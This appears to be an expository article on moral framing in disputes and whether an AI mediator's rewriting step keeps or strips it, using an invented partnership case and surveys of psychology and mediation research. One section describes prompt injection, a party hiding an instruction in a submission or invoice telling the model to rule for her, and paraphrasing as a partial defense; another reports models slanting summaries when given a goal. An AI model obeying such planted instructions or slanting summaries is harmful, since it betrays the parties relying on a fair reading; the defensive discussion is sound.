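# Moral framing in disputes and whether it survives paraphrase by an AI mediator

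## How a party's statement reaches an AI mediator and why it is rewritten first

Moral framing describes a dispute in terms that make a moral value, such as fairness, loyalty or a right, appear to decide it. It is common because disputes tend to begin with a grievance, whereas a buyer who only wants a lower price has no need to accuse the seller of cheating. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) distinguish disputes from ordinary deal-making because a dispute centers on a perceived wrong, with one side making a claim that the other rejects.

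Large language models now help people settle disputes, and some systems restate each party's statement before a model evaluates it. The restatement should remove rhetoric without changing the party's case. This is reasonable for much rhetoric, but moral language is harder to handle. An accusation such as "you cheated me" may be the substance of the complaint, which a mediator has to weigh, but it may also turn a reader against the accused before any grounds are given.

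### Ana and Ben

In an invented case, Ana and Ben ran a design firm for twenty years until Ben left and clients followed him. Ana writes to a mediator that Ben "betrayed this firm and stole our clients" and that fairness requires repayment. Ben answers that clients are free to choose and that he has a right to earn a living. They dispute whether their contract barred soliciting clients, and neither has said whether Ben approached the clients or they approached him.

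"Betrayed" and "stole" are moral labels, which are words or phrases that class an act or a person as right or wrong without stating the grounds. A moral claim is an assertion that someone acted wrongly, or is owed something, with grounds that a reader can examine. Ana would be making a moral claim if she wrote that Ben had promised not to solicit the firm's clients, solicited them anyway, and should therefore hand over the fees. Her actual appeal to fairness falls between the two, because she names a value but does not say what Ben did that was unfair or how much money would put it right. Ben's appeal to his "right to earn a living" has the same problem. Few people would deny that he has this right, but it is not obvious that it extends to the clients of a firm he has just left.

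Moral foundations theory gives psychologists a vocabulary for the values behind such words. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set it out in 2004, and it traces moral judgments to a small set of intuitions that cultures build on in different ways. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* lists the original five as care (protecting others from suffering), fairness (justice and equitable treatment), loyalty (allegiance to one's group), authority (respect for hierarchy and rules) and purity (avoiding contamination). Liberty, the resentment people feel toward those who dominate them, is a common candidate for a sixth, and honor and ownership are other candidates. "Betrayed" appeals to loyalty, which *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* connects with anger at those who deviate from the group. "Stole" appeals to ownership, if ownership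 belongs on the list, and Ben's reply appeals to liberty.

Researchers dispute whether this is the right list. Zakharin, Bates and Jonason (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analyzed questionnaire answers from 11,496 people and found that five foundations fitted the answers poorly and seven fitted them well. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, argue from twelve studies that people share a concern with harm and differ in their assumptions about who is vulnerable to it, and that there are no separate foundations. The names are still useful for sorting what Ana and Ben appeal to.

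### Who decides, and whom a party has to convince

A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement but has no power to make them accept one. The Singapore Convention, a treaty on mediated settlements, describes a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution" (quoted in a lecture published by the United Nations, 2025). A judge or an arbitrator, by contrast, decides the dispute. Arbitration starts from the parties' agreement, but according to WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, a party that has agreed to arbitrate cannot withdraw on its own, and the arbitrator's decision binds it.

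This changes the audience for a moral appeal. According to WIPO's guide for parties, *Mediation*, a party in arbitration has to convince the tribunal, whereas one in mediation has to convince the other side. The word "betrayed" might help Ana before an arbitrator, but it is unlikely to make Ben pay more and may make him walk out.

In practice the mediator is often part of the audience too. WIPO distinguishes facilitative mediation, in which the mediator helps each side understand the other, from evaluative mediation, in which the mediator also gives a non-binding assessment of the dispute. AI mediators seem to lean toward evaluation. Dyspute.ai's AI mediator, Adri, interviews each party privately and then proposes a non-binding settlement before any bargaining, as the company's founder Renee Jackson explains in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari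 and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's work in online quarrels into judgment, which means evaluating the fairness and emotional course of the conversation, and steering, which means writing messages to calm the participants.

Hale and Gratch saw something similar in an experiment where participants played the seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey and a language model played the buyer. The mediator was a person or another model, and some disputes had no mediator. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, who were novices. A proposal that Ben pay Ana half of what she asks implies some view of how strong her demand is, although suggesting terms is not the same as judging the merits, and Jackson says that Adri does no legal analysis. Ana's wording can affect that view of her demand even though the proposal binds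 nobody.

### From submission to proposal

In its fullest form the process has five steps.

1. Ana and Ben each send the mediator a submission, the statement in which a party sets out its case.
2. A model called the rewriter paraphrases or summarizes each submission.
3. The system extracts the claims from the rewritten text: what happened, what each party wants and on what grounds.
4. Another model, the weighing model, reads the claims of both sides and judges how strong they are.
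5. The weighing model proposes a settlement, or a verdict if the procedure calls for one.

Real systems merge some of these steps and skip others. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do the rewriting and extraction together. The model turned the description of an insurance or domain-name dispute into a structured summary, with headings for agreed facts, points of disagreement, and each side's demands and arguments. The researchers then prompted models to name the stronger party, accept or reject each demand, and grade each argument as strong or weak. These outputs were advice to a human judge. A human also issues the award in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*.

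Mistakes made early in this sequence are hard to catch later. If the weighing model never sees Ana's own words, it cannot check what the rewriter dropped or added. Extraction can also misclassify claims. In a sample summary from Pawar and colleagues, the insurer's contested account of when and where a vehicle was stolen is listed under facts that both parties agree on.

### What rewriting should remove and what it should keep

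One reason for rewriting is security. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is given to read as one stretch of text, so it can treat a sentence in that material as an instruction. Ana could add a line to her submission, or hide one in an attached invoice, that tells the model to rule for her. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Paraphrasing the submission before the weighing model reads it may prevent this, because the paraphrase removes the exact wording and can turn the command into a report, such as "Ana asks the mediator to rule in her favor."

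Paraphrasing is only a partial defense against planted instructions. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) credits the idea to Jain and colleagues, who proposed passing a user's input through a second model before the main model reads it. They found some benefit, but the second model also reads the planted instruction and may obey it. According to *PARSE* (2026), paraphrase works well against injections with distinctive phrasing but also rewrites legitimate authoritative language. If Ana quotes the contract's clause on soliciting clients, a paraphrase could lose the words that settle the dispute.

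Flattery, repetition and intensity are milder problems. Ana might write that such an experienced mediator will surely see through Ben, or accuse him of theft in every paragraph, or write the accusation in capitals. None of this adds a reason for repayment, and a rewriter can state the accusation once and calmly without losing any of Ana's argument.

Another reason designers of AI mediators lower the intensity of statements is that they expect angry people to be less willing to compromise. Dyspute.ai scores everything a party submits for abusive language, and Jackson told Mediation Magazine that the aim is to bring the emotional temperature down. AI mediators do appear to calm people. In the jersey experiment, Hale and Gratch had a language model score the seller's negative emotion from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator spoke, but did not fall significantly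 after a human mediator spoke. It is less clear that calmer people settle more often. Someone walked away from 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58% of those with a human one and 54% of those with none, but in a sample of 164 disputes, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

The rewriter should keep what happened, what the party wants and why, including the accusation. Whether it does depends largely on its instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on AI agents, includes a defense in which a rewriter is told to produce "neutral, factual information only". That instruction is sensible for a file or a program's output, but it would reduce Ana's submission to a report that Ben left and clients followed. Her view that he wronged her and owes her money is not factual information in the ordinary sense, so a rewriter that followed the instruction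 strictly would remove her complaint before the mediator read the submission.

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a prototype that detects hostile messages between the parties and uses GPT-4 to offer the sender a calmer version. The prompt tells the model to keep the content but make it less confrontational and more encouraging for a settlement. The accusation survived in one published example but not in another. In the first, the sender blamed a neighbor for an overhanging tree ("you could have fixed it!!"), and the new version still said that timely action by the neighbor could have avoided the situation. In the second, a sender who was owed 1,000 dollars wrote "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!" The new version kept the debt but dropped the accusation, and it proposed to discuss the debt "as friends" even though the sender had just ended the friendship.

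A newer model than GPT-4 might handle that message better. But the prompt's two goals conflict, because an accurate version of the message would not encourage a settlement. The senders in *LLMediator* could at least reject the suggestion and send their own words. A party whose submission is rewritten before a model weighs it has that choice only if the designers provide it.

### Influence that is part of the meaning

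A perfect rewriter would turn any two submissions with the same meaning into the same text. No trick of wording could then affect the proposal, because the weighing model would read the same text either way. But the rewriter would not protect against false claims, which have their effect through meaning. If Ana falsely writes that Ben copied the client list the night before he left, a faithful rewriter has to pass the allegation on, even though it counts against him, because leaving it out would amount to deciding the case. Bad arguments that happen to persuade would also get through, because their wording isn't what makes them bad.

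Moral framing is the hard case because it may belong to the wording, the meaning or both. "Stole" is a harsh word for what Ben did, and a rewriter ought to soften harsh words. But it also means that Ben took something he had no right to take, which Ana presumably wants to assert. Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate thick terms. "Ben took clients with him" keeps the event but drops the accusation. "Ben wrongfully took the firm's clients" keeps the accusation, and probably much of the original's persuasive force. "Ben solicited clients in breach of the contract" is calm and specific, but it attributes to Ana a claim that she did not make and that Ben would contest.

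Keeping an accusation in a summary does less harm when the summary also keeps the grounds for it. In the vehicle case, the insurer alleged that the owner had obtained the policy by fraud, and the summary that Pawar and colleagues print keeps both the word "fraudulent" and the insurer's reasons. The insurer maintained that the theft took place on December 18, 2002, the day before the policy began, and that the owner had presented a different vehicle for inspection. India's national consumer commission could compare these claims with the police investigation, which had found no discrepancy in the owner's account of a theft on December 23. The commission upheld an order that the insurer pay.

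Ana says "stole" but gives no date and no police report. She may be using the word as shorthand for a broken promise that she could document if asked, or she may have no grounds for it. In the second case, "stole" would be a manipulative label, meaning a moral label that sways the decision although its grounds are missing or would not support it. A rewriter that has only the submission cannot determine which is true.

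## What a moral framing of a dispute is made of

Ana's complaint that Ben "betrayed this firm and stole our clients" is a moral framing. Such a framing usually combines a value, a demand, roles for the people involved, a classification of what happened and a choice of facts. Some of these are expressed in single words that a rewriter can replace, but others depend on how the party arranges the account and can remain after the rewriter has removed every harsh word.

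### Values, demands and roles

In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) at Heidelberg University present a scheme for marking values, demands and roles in a text. They study moralizations, which are arguments that invoke a moral value to justify a demand or a position. A passage counts only if it contains a moral value and a demand, and uses the value to support the demand. One of their examples says that we should all stop eating meat because it causes animals unnecessary suffering. Moralization is slightly narrower than moral framing, since people can describe a quarrel in moral terms without demanding anything, but a party who writes to a mediator nearly always wants something.

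The demand can be implicit. Another example is the observation that women still earn less than men even though Germany's constitution guarantees equality. It contains no explicit demand, so the annotators wrote out the implied one: "Women should be paid equally." The scheme then assigns people to four roles. The demander makes the demand, the addressee is supposed to meet it, the beneficiary would gain from it, and the "maleficiary" would lose by it. The scheme also classifies values under the five original moral foundations plus liberty, each with a positive and a negative side, such as fairness and cheating.

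The researchers built a dictionary of about 3,000 German words that can signal morality and searched for five-sentence passages containing at least one of them. The passages came from parliamentary debates, newspaper commentaries, interviews, letters to the editor, court reports, non-fiction books and Wikipedia discussion pages. The corpus has 11,503 passages. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently decided whether each passage moralized, and an expert settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

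That is good agreement for this kind of judgment, but it seems to depend on training. When five people later annotated the same 150 passages, the two student assistants found moralizing in 23% to 24% of them, while the three more experienced researchers averaged 38%. Becker and colleagues suggest that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than their definition. Two careful readers could therefore interpret an instruction to "remove moralizing language" quite differently.

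Among the passages that moralized, 53% of the demands were explicit and 47% implicit. A paraphrase that restated only what each sentence says would lose nearly half of the demands in texts like these. Implicit demands are probably less common in submissions to a mediator, because a mediator can ask each side what it wants. Still, Ben never writes that he should owe Ana nothing, and leaves the mediator to infer it from his right to earn a living.

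Writers also leave many of the roles unstated. On average, a moralizing passage mentioned 0.65 beneficiaries and 0.64 addressees, but only 0.42 demanders and 0.10 people who would lose. The researchers conclude that moralizing tends to emphasize good outcomes more than blame. That is unlikely to hold for private disputes, where the aim is often to blame someone. The four roles also don't include the person accused. Ben would appear as the addressee of Ana's demand and as the person who would lose by it, but neither role records that she thinks he did wrong. A list of roles for disputes should also include a wrongdoer and a victim.

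Harm and care were the most common values overall, at 22% and 16%, while authority and its opposite, subversion, together made up about 5%. On Wikipedia's discussion pages, which are more like quarrels between individuals than most of the corpus is, fairness and cheating made up 47% of the values, as editors accused each other of slanting articles. Only about 120 of the Wikipedia passages contained moralizing, so the figure is rough, but it fits the idea that people who share a set of rules argue about who is breaking them.

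### Moral words without moralizing

Every passage in the corpus contains a word from the moral dictionary, but only 21% moralize. Becker and colleagues illustrate the difference with two short texts about child poverty. In the first, the writer complains that a mayor ignores child poverty in favor of prestige projects and demands that politicians answer for their mistakes. The second contains the same charged phrase but makes no demand, and only reports that researchers collected data on child poverty.

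The figure of 21% is probably too low. When three experts rechecked the supposedly neutral passages in one part of the corpus, they found 278 more that contained moralizing. The share of moralizing passages in that part is 45%, compared with 18% in the rest. Even at 45%, most passages with a moral word contain no moralizing.

A simple filter that deletes or softens any sentence containing a word from a list would flag every passage in this corpus, and between 55% and 79% of its flags would be mistaken. It would be wrong more often than average on legal material. Only 12% of the court reports moralized, presumably because people who write about law use words such as "guilt" and "right" as ordinary vocabulary. If Ana and Ben's partnership agreement imposes a "duty of loyalty", that clause may be the best evidence either of them has, and the filter would flag it along with "betrayed".

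Counting moral words works better than looking for a single one. From the 150 passages, the researchers picked out the clearest cases, on which at least 80% of the human annotators and 80% of the model runs agreed. Five or more moral words appeared in 28 of the 31 clear moralizations and in 9 of the 36 clearly neutral passages. A filter set at five words would catch most of the obvious moralizing but also damage a quarter of the obviously neutral passages. It would presumably do worse on the passages that people disagree about. It would also miss Ana's accusation, which is only a few words long.

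A filter can also miss moral framing that uses no moral words. The corpus cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers found all of its passages by searching for such words. Suppose Ana told the mediator, "I covered for Ben the year he was ill. On his last Friday he said he was at the dentist, and he was having lunch with our biggest client." None of these words would appear on a list of moral terms, but readers would still recognize the accusation. Language models, which can read whole sentences, do better than a word list, but most of the demands they overlooked in the 150 passages were implicit.

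### How a grievance becomes a moral claim

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes how someone comes to see a loss as a wrong, which a corpus of finished texts cannot show. It divides the process into three steps, called naming, blaming and claiming. Its main example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and for years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job. Naming happens when a worker comes to see the condition as an injury. Blaming happens when the worker holds the employer or the manufacturer responsible, which turns the injury into a grievance. Claiming means telling that party and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects any part of it, and even a delay or a compromise offer can count as a rejection.

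Moral content enters when the person assigns blame. Felstiner and colleagues define a grievance as an injury that the injured person believes violates a norm and could be remedied. Someone who complains about the weather has no grievance in this sense, because nobody is at fault. A party's grievance therefore has moral content before they write it down. By the time Ana contacts a mediator, she has already decided that Ben is to blame for her loss of income, rather than the market or herself, and she needed some norm to decide that.

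Ana could base a complaint about the same loss on any of several norms. If she thinks Ben broke a promise, her complaint is about fairness or contract, and the wording of the promise matters most. If she thinks a partner of twenty years should not compete with the firm at all, her complaint is about loyalty, and it may stand even if he promised nothing. If she regards the client list as the firm's property, she is asserting a right. The relevant evidence and the suitable remedy depend on the norm. Repayment would answer a complaint about property fairly well, whereas someone who feels betrayed may care more about an apology.

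During a dispute, people can also change the norm they rely on. After talking to a lawyer, a client may decide that the opponent acted in bad faith rather than by mistake, even though nothing new has happened between the parties. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman in Chicago who told a television program how she had won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. Felstiner and colleagues interpret this as a case where a legal victory turned shame into outrage. They also suggest that counseling may remove moral content from a dispute, while litigation may intensify blame. They offer these ideas as proposals for research and support them with examples, but the article does not measure the size of these effects.

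They conclude that "a transformed dispute can actually become the dispute," which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the real quarrel by removing the rhetoric. Ana may have been worried about income at first and may now mainly want someone to acknowledge that Ben wronged her. If so, a rewriter that reduced her submission to a disagreement over fees would describe a dispute she no longer has.

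### The kind of talk decides what the act was

Parties also name the act itself, and the name depends on the kind of talk they use. In *Getting Justice and Getting Even*, Merry distinguished three kinds of talk among working-class New Englanders who took family and neighborhood quarrels to court or mediation. Moral talk concerns relationships and what neighbors or relatives owe one another. Legal talk concerns property, rights and evidence. In therapeutic talk, which comes from the helping professions, bad conduct is a problem that calls for help. A father's behavior can be called vengeful in moral talk and a symptom of alcoholism in therapeutic talk, and each name suggests a different response.

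Ben's departure can be described in the same ways. In legal terms, he may have breached a clause on soliciting clients. In moral terms, he abandoned a partner of twenty years. In therapeutic terms, two people have failed to come to terms with the end of a long working relationship. The therapeutic version is the gentlest, and an AI mediator meant to calm the parties might well use it. But it favors Ben, because it treats nobody as at fault, which is roughly what he would like the mediator to conclude.

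A party or official who controls the kind of talk used in a dispute has some control over which facts count. *Language, Law, and Social Meanings*, Mertz's review of Merry's book, retells a case in which a judge first urged two people to treat their quarrel as a social problem, then announced a legal decision when they would not. One party's complaints about the state of her apartment then became irrelevant, because she was the other party's former lover and not technically a tenant. Merry also found that litigants who knew the system could insist on legal talk and resist a move to the other kinds. Merry's evidence comes from three mediation programs and the courts in two towns. Mertz would have liked to know whether different kinds of plaintiffs and defendants used moral talk more or less often.

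### Choosing and wording true facts

A party can frame a dispute just by choosing which facts to present. Mertz also reviews a study of small claims courts by John Conley and William O'Barr, who contrast accounts built around rules with accounts built around relationships. In one of their cases, tenants had rented a run-down house that they hoped to repair and buy. They wanted their deposit back and $1,000 for repairs, and said that the landlords had misrepresented how much work the house needed. In court they said they were "in a bind" and had a month to find somewhere to live. The landlords talked about the inspection before the tenants moved in. The tenants lost. They had presented the case as one about need, while the landlords had made it depend on what the tenants had known.

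Very small words can have a similar effect. Mertz describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Loftus showed witnesses a film and then asked about a broken headlight that was not in it. Witnesses were much more likely to report seeing one if the question was about "the broken headlight" than if it was about "a broken headlight", because "the" presupposes that there was one. Ana's phrase "our clients" similarly presupposes that clients belong to a firm, which is a large part of what she and Ben disagree about. A rewriter looking for loaded language is unlikely to flag "our".

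*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measures how much a goal changes the way a language model presents a fixed set of facts. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone with a decision to make, such as a family comparing health insurance plans, and supplies six invented facts, three that favor a particular choice and three that count against it. A model summarizes the same facts, given in the same order, under two sets of instructions. The neutral version asks only for a concise summary to support the decision. The other version gives the model a role and a goal, such as that of an enrollment specialist whose program wants more families to sign up.

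The researchers compared the two summaries on five points: which facts the model included, how much text it gave to each side, which side it put first, whether it kept the numbers, and whether its wording favored the goal. To measure wording, another model scored each restated fact as 1 if the wording helped the goal, 0 if it was neutral and -1 if it hurt the goal. The framing effect is the average score with the goal minus the average score without it.

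Across 12 model configurations, having a goal hardly affected which facts appeared. Models included 99.6% of the unfavorable facts in their neutral summaries and 98.5% when they had a goal. But the framing score rose by 0.20 on average, and significantly for all 12. Favorable facts also appeared earlier. Out of every 100 pairs of a favorable and an unfavorable fact, the favorable one came first in about 11 more than in the neutral summaries, counting ties as half. One model turned an annual maximum of $8,900 in out-of-pocket costs into "just $8,900", and described a plan that covered outside doctors only in listed emergencies as an "emergency safety net".

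Readers noticed the difference, at least in the clearest cases. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56% of the time in the 25 pairs with the highest scores, and 14% of the time in the 25 with the lowest.

This is only indirect evidence about people like Ana. Giannouris and colleagues tested models that were promoting an institution's interests, and the effect was close to zero for most models in the scenarios about law. Ana can also leave out whatever hurts her case, which the models couldn't do in practice because they were given a list of six facts.

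The results apply more directly to the rewriter, because Westermann and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar goal when they told it to make messages more encouraging of a settlement. If a designer checks only whether every fact survived the rewriting, nearly all of the slanted summaries in *JANUS* would pass. But directly instructing two smaller models not to soften or amplify any fact reduced the framing effect from 0.18 to 0.07 in one and from 0.23 to 0.09 in the other.

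### Ana's and Ben's statements taken apart

The table sorts the two statements into these parts. Its last column shows whether a rewriter could find each part in single words or would have to look at how the account is built.

| Part | Ana | Ben | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Loyalty ("betrayed"), ownership ("stole", "our"), fairness | Liberty ("free", "right") | Single words |
| Demand | Ben should repay; no amount given | Implicit: Ben should owe nothing | A clause in Ana's statement, the structure of Ben's |
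| Roles | The firm is the victim and would benefit; Ben is the wrongdoer and should pay | Clients make their own choices; Ben is a person earning a living; the firm is absent | Structure |
| Classification of the act | Betrayal and theft | Free choice and ordinary work | Single words in Ana's statement, whole phrases in Ben's |
| Choice of facts | Ben ended up with the clients | The clients chose where to go | Structure |

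Ana presents the firm as the injured party, although the money would presumably go to her. This makes her demand look less self-interested. It also follows a common pattern in the Heidelberg corpus, where institutions and social groups made up 62% of the people and bodies mentioned in moralizing passages.

Grammar also assigns roles. In Ana's sentence Ben acts and the clients are something he takes, while in Ben's reply the clients act and he appears only as someone with a living to earn. A rewriter could replace "stole" with "took" and still show Ben acting on clients who have no say.

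Ben's statement is just as much a moral framing as Ana's, but a rewriter would probably leave it almost unchanged because it contains no harsh words. "Clients are free to choose" is true, but it also suggests that the clients came to Ben on their own initiative, which he has not said. If a rewriter softens Ana's accusation and leaves Ben's sentence alone, the mediator will read a weakened version of her case next to his full one.

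## How far moral appeals persuade people

Ana accuses Ben of betrayal because loyalty matters to her, but the accusation may not persuade a reader who cares more about other values. Psychologists have studied this problem mainly in politics, through moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. For example, someone who wants conservatives to accept same-sex marriage might describe same-sex couples as patriotic instead of appealing to equal rights.

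Experiments suggest moral appeals can persuade people, but the effects are modest and uneven, and arguments without moral language sometimes do as well or better. Moral appeals also seem to make people less willing to compromise, which could matter more in a dispute than in an election.

### The founding experiments

The research starts from surveys in which American liberals put more weight than conservatives on the moral foundations of care and fairness, and less on loyalty, authority and purity. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) suspected that conservatives cared less about the environment partly because campaigners so often discussed it in terms of harm. Coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment, and found more appeals to harm and care than to any other foundation.

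The researchers then recruited 308 people through Craigslist and gave each one of three texts. One described the destruction of the environment and urged readers to care for it. Another described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to purify it. The third was a history of neckties. The purity text largely eliminated the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. However, the two environmental texts came with different photographs, such as a destroyed forest with the first and a person drinking contaminated water with the second, so the photographs may explain part of the effect.

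People rarely reframe an argument to fit their audience's values without being told to. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, and offered those who succeeded a chance at a $50 bonus. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals, while 74% appealed to liberal values. When 84 conservatives tried to convince liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, 8% appealed to liberal values. Ana, too, probably writes about betrayal because she feels betrayed, and has not worked out which values an arbitrator is likely to hold.

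Four further experiments in *From Gulf to Bridge* tested whether reframed arguments are more persuasive. Participants read a short opinion article and rated their agreement with its position from 1 to 5.

- Conservatives who read that uninsured people mean more disease and contamination supported the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, 0.38 points more than conservatives who read that health care is a right.
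- Liberals supported high military spending 0.52 points more when they read that the military helps disadvantaged people overcome poverty than when they read that it unites the nation.
- Conservatives supported same-sex marriage 0.58 points more after reading about proud, patriotic couples than after reading about equal treatment.
- Liberals supported official English 0.42 points more after reading that it would spare immigrants discrimination than after reading about neckties.

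The same-sex marriage experiment also included a neutral article on the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the usual equality argument supported same-sex marriage about as much as those who read about skiing, so the argument had neither persuaded them nor reduced their support.

These are respectable effects for a single article, but the experiments were small, with 258 to 306 participants each, and some estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the health law ran from 0.03 to 0.72 points. The estimates for conservatives also describe people who were not very conservative, because the samples leaned left and the analysis estimated the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average. In the health care experiment, that person would score about 4.7 on a seven-point scale where 4 means moderate.

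### Reviews and failed replications

In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) reviewed a decade of research and judged the technique effective on a wide range of divisive topics. Most of the messages studied promoted a policy, but one experiment by Voelkel and Feinberg used an accusation against a person, which is closer to Ana's case. Participants read that Donald Trump was unfit for office, either because he discriminated against minorities or because he had been disloyal to the country by dodging the draft. Conservatives supported him less after reading the accusation of disloyalty.

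The review also cites several studies with inconsistent results. Feinberg and Willer suggest that some messages may not have tied the policy closely enough to the value, or may have buried the moral argument among others. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher can blame almost any failure on a badly written message.

Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, reduced this problem by testing their messages first. They wrote appeals to protect the environment out of loyalty, respect for authority or concern for purity, and 96 people in a pilot study matched the messages to the intended values at rates well above chance. In the main study, 705 American adults read one of these messages or an environmental message without the added moral appeal. None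 of the moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than the control message did, either in intentions to conserve or in willingness to receive more information. The researchers had registered their plan before collecting the data.

This was a harder test than a comparison with a text about neckties, because the control group also read a plea to protect the environment. It is also closer to what happens when a rewriter removes a moral appeal and leaves the rest of the party's case in place. But one failure does not refute the earlier work. Kim and colleagues mention a Turkish study that reproduced the 2013 purity result. They also mention an American study by Hurst and Stern, in which a reframed message raised conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels but had little effect on their intentions to act.

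*Framing Morality*, a systematic review of 57 randomized experiments from 34 publications, reaches a more cautious conclusion than Feinberg and Willer did. Moral appeals can change attitudes and behavior, particularly when they fit the audience's ideology, but it remains unclear whether they are more persuasive than other appeals. In some experiments, nonmoral arguments did as well or better, especially when people did not see the issue as strongly moral. Some moral appeals also backfired with people who knew little about the issue or whose ideology conflicted with the message.

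The most encouraging evidence from outside surveys is a field experiment by Kalla and colleagues in which canvassers talked to people at their doors about abortion. *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention* (Selterman, Welker and Duong, 2025) describes the experiment. The canvassers asked people about their values and listened for a particular one, such as care or loyalty. They then gave either a standard argument for abortion rights or one built on the value they had heard. The tailored argument produced significantly more support for abortion rights. Ana can tailor her submission in this way only if she knows something about the person or model that will read it.

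### Moral appeals compared with information

The largest comparison of moral appeals with plain information comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most of them discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

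The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to concentrate on facts and evidence, to tell stories, to draw out the person's views before arguing, or to connect the position to the person's core moral values (moral reframing). The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

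A likely reason is that much of the persuasion came from facts. Instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to make them more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model that devoted its replies to values may have offered fewer facts. Models given the basic instruction could also use moral appeals whenever they seemed useful, so the result doesn't show that such appeals have no effect. The models also had to work out a stranger's values, often from a short conversation, and may have guessed wrong.

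A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% otherwise. But false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

If disputes work similarly, a rewriter that removes Ana's moral language but leaves in her factual allegations would keep the more persuasive part of her submission, whether or not the allegations are true.

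### Moral arguments make compromise harder

In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) looked for side effects of moral persuasion. They ran three experiments with American adults, using messages that opposed a new technology. The first was about crime surveillance and the other two about algorithms that help employers choose whom to hire.

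Every participant read a neutral description of the technology, and all but the control group also read an argument against it and a factual example. The moral arguments were that the technology harmed people, violated their liberty or treated them unfairly. The nonmoral argument was that it was expensive and inefficient. Participants then rated their support for the technology and their moral conviction (how far their position was connected to their core moral beliefs and sense of right and wrong). In the first two experiments, they had answered the same questions a week earlier, and the analysis took those answers into account.

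The table gives the effect of each argument compared with the control text, measured in Cohen's d, the difference between group means in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment | Argument | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost and inefficiency | −0.43 | −0.10 (not significant) |
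| Hiring (1,590 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost and inefficiency | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring, with measures of compromise (1,015 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Cost and inefficiency | −0.67 | −0.20 |

The moral and nonmoral arguments were about equally effective at turning people against the technology. Reading a moral argument also strengthened people's moral conviction, meaning they saw their position as more of a moral matter, while reading about costs weakened it.

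The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise in several ways, including by asking participants to rate politicians and managers who shared their view, some of whom would negotiate and some of whom would not. Participants who had read the moral argument supported the uncompromising politician more than did the control group (d = 0.22) or the group that had read about costs (d = 0.16). The results for managers were similar but weaker. Support for the politician who would negotiate did not differ significantly between the groups.

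Participants also played a bargaining game for real money. Each chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the hiring algorithm to none, and got a deal only if their partner chose the same one. The researchers told them that their partner held the opposite view. People who had read the moral argument conceded less than the control group, although the difference was small (d = 0.16).

Anger and disgust may explain part of this. Compared with the control text, both were higher after the moral arguments but not after the nonmoral ones. People who felt more disgust also reported stronger moral conviction. Kodapanakkal and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

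These results seem to give a mediator reason to remove moral language, since Ana may become less willing to settle if she keeps reading her complaint as a story of betrayal, even an accurate one. But the nonmoral argument lowered moral conviction without making people concede more than the control group in the bargaining game. It also gave different reasons from the moral argument, so it was not a paraphrase. The equivalent for Ana would be to replace "Ben betrayed us" with "losing these clients will cost the firm a lot of money", which might calm her but would no longer be an accusation. The experiments do not show what happens when someone keeps a moral argument and only softens its words.

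### Why moral appeals work, and what a paraphrase would change

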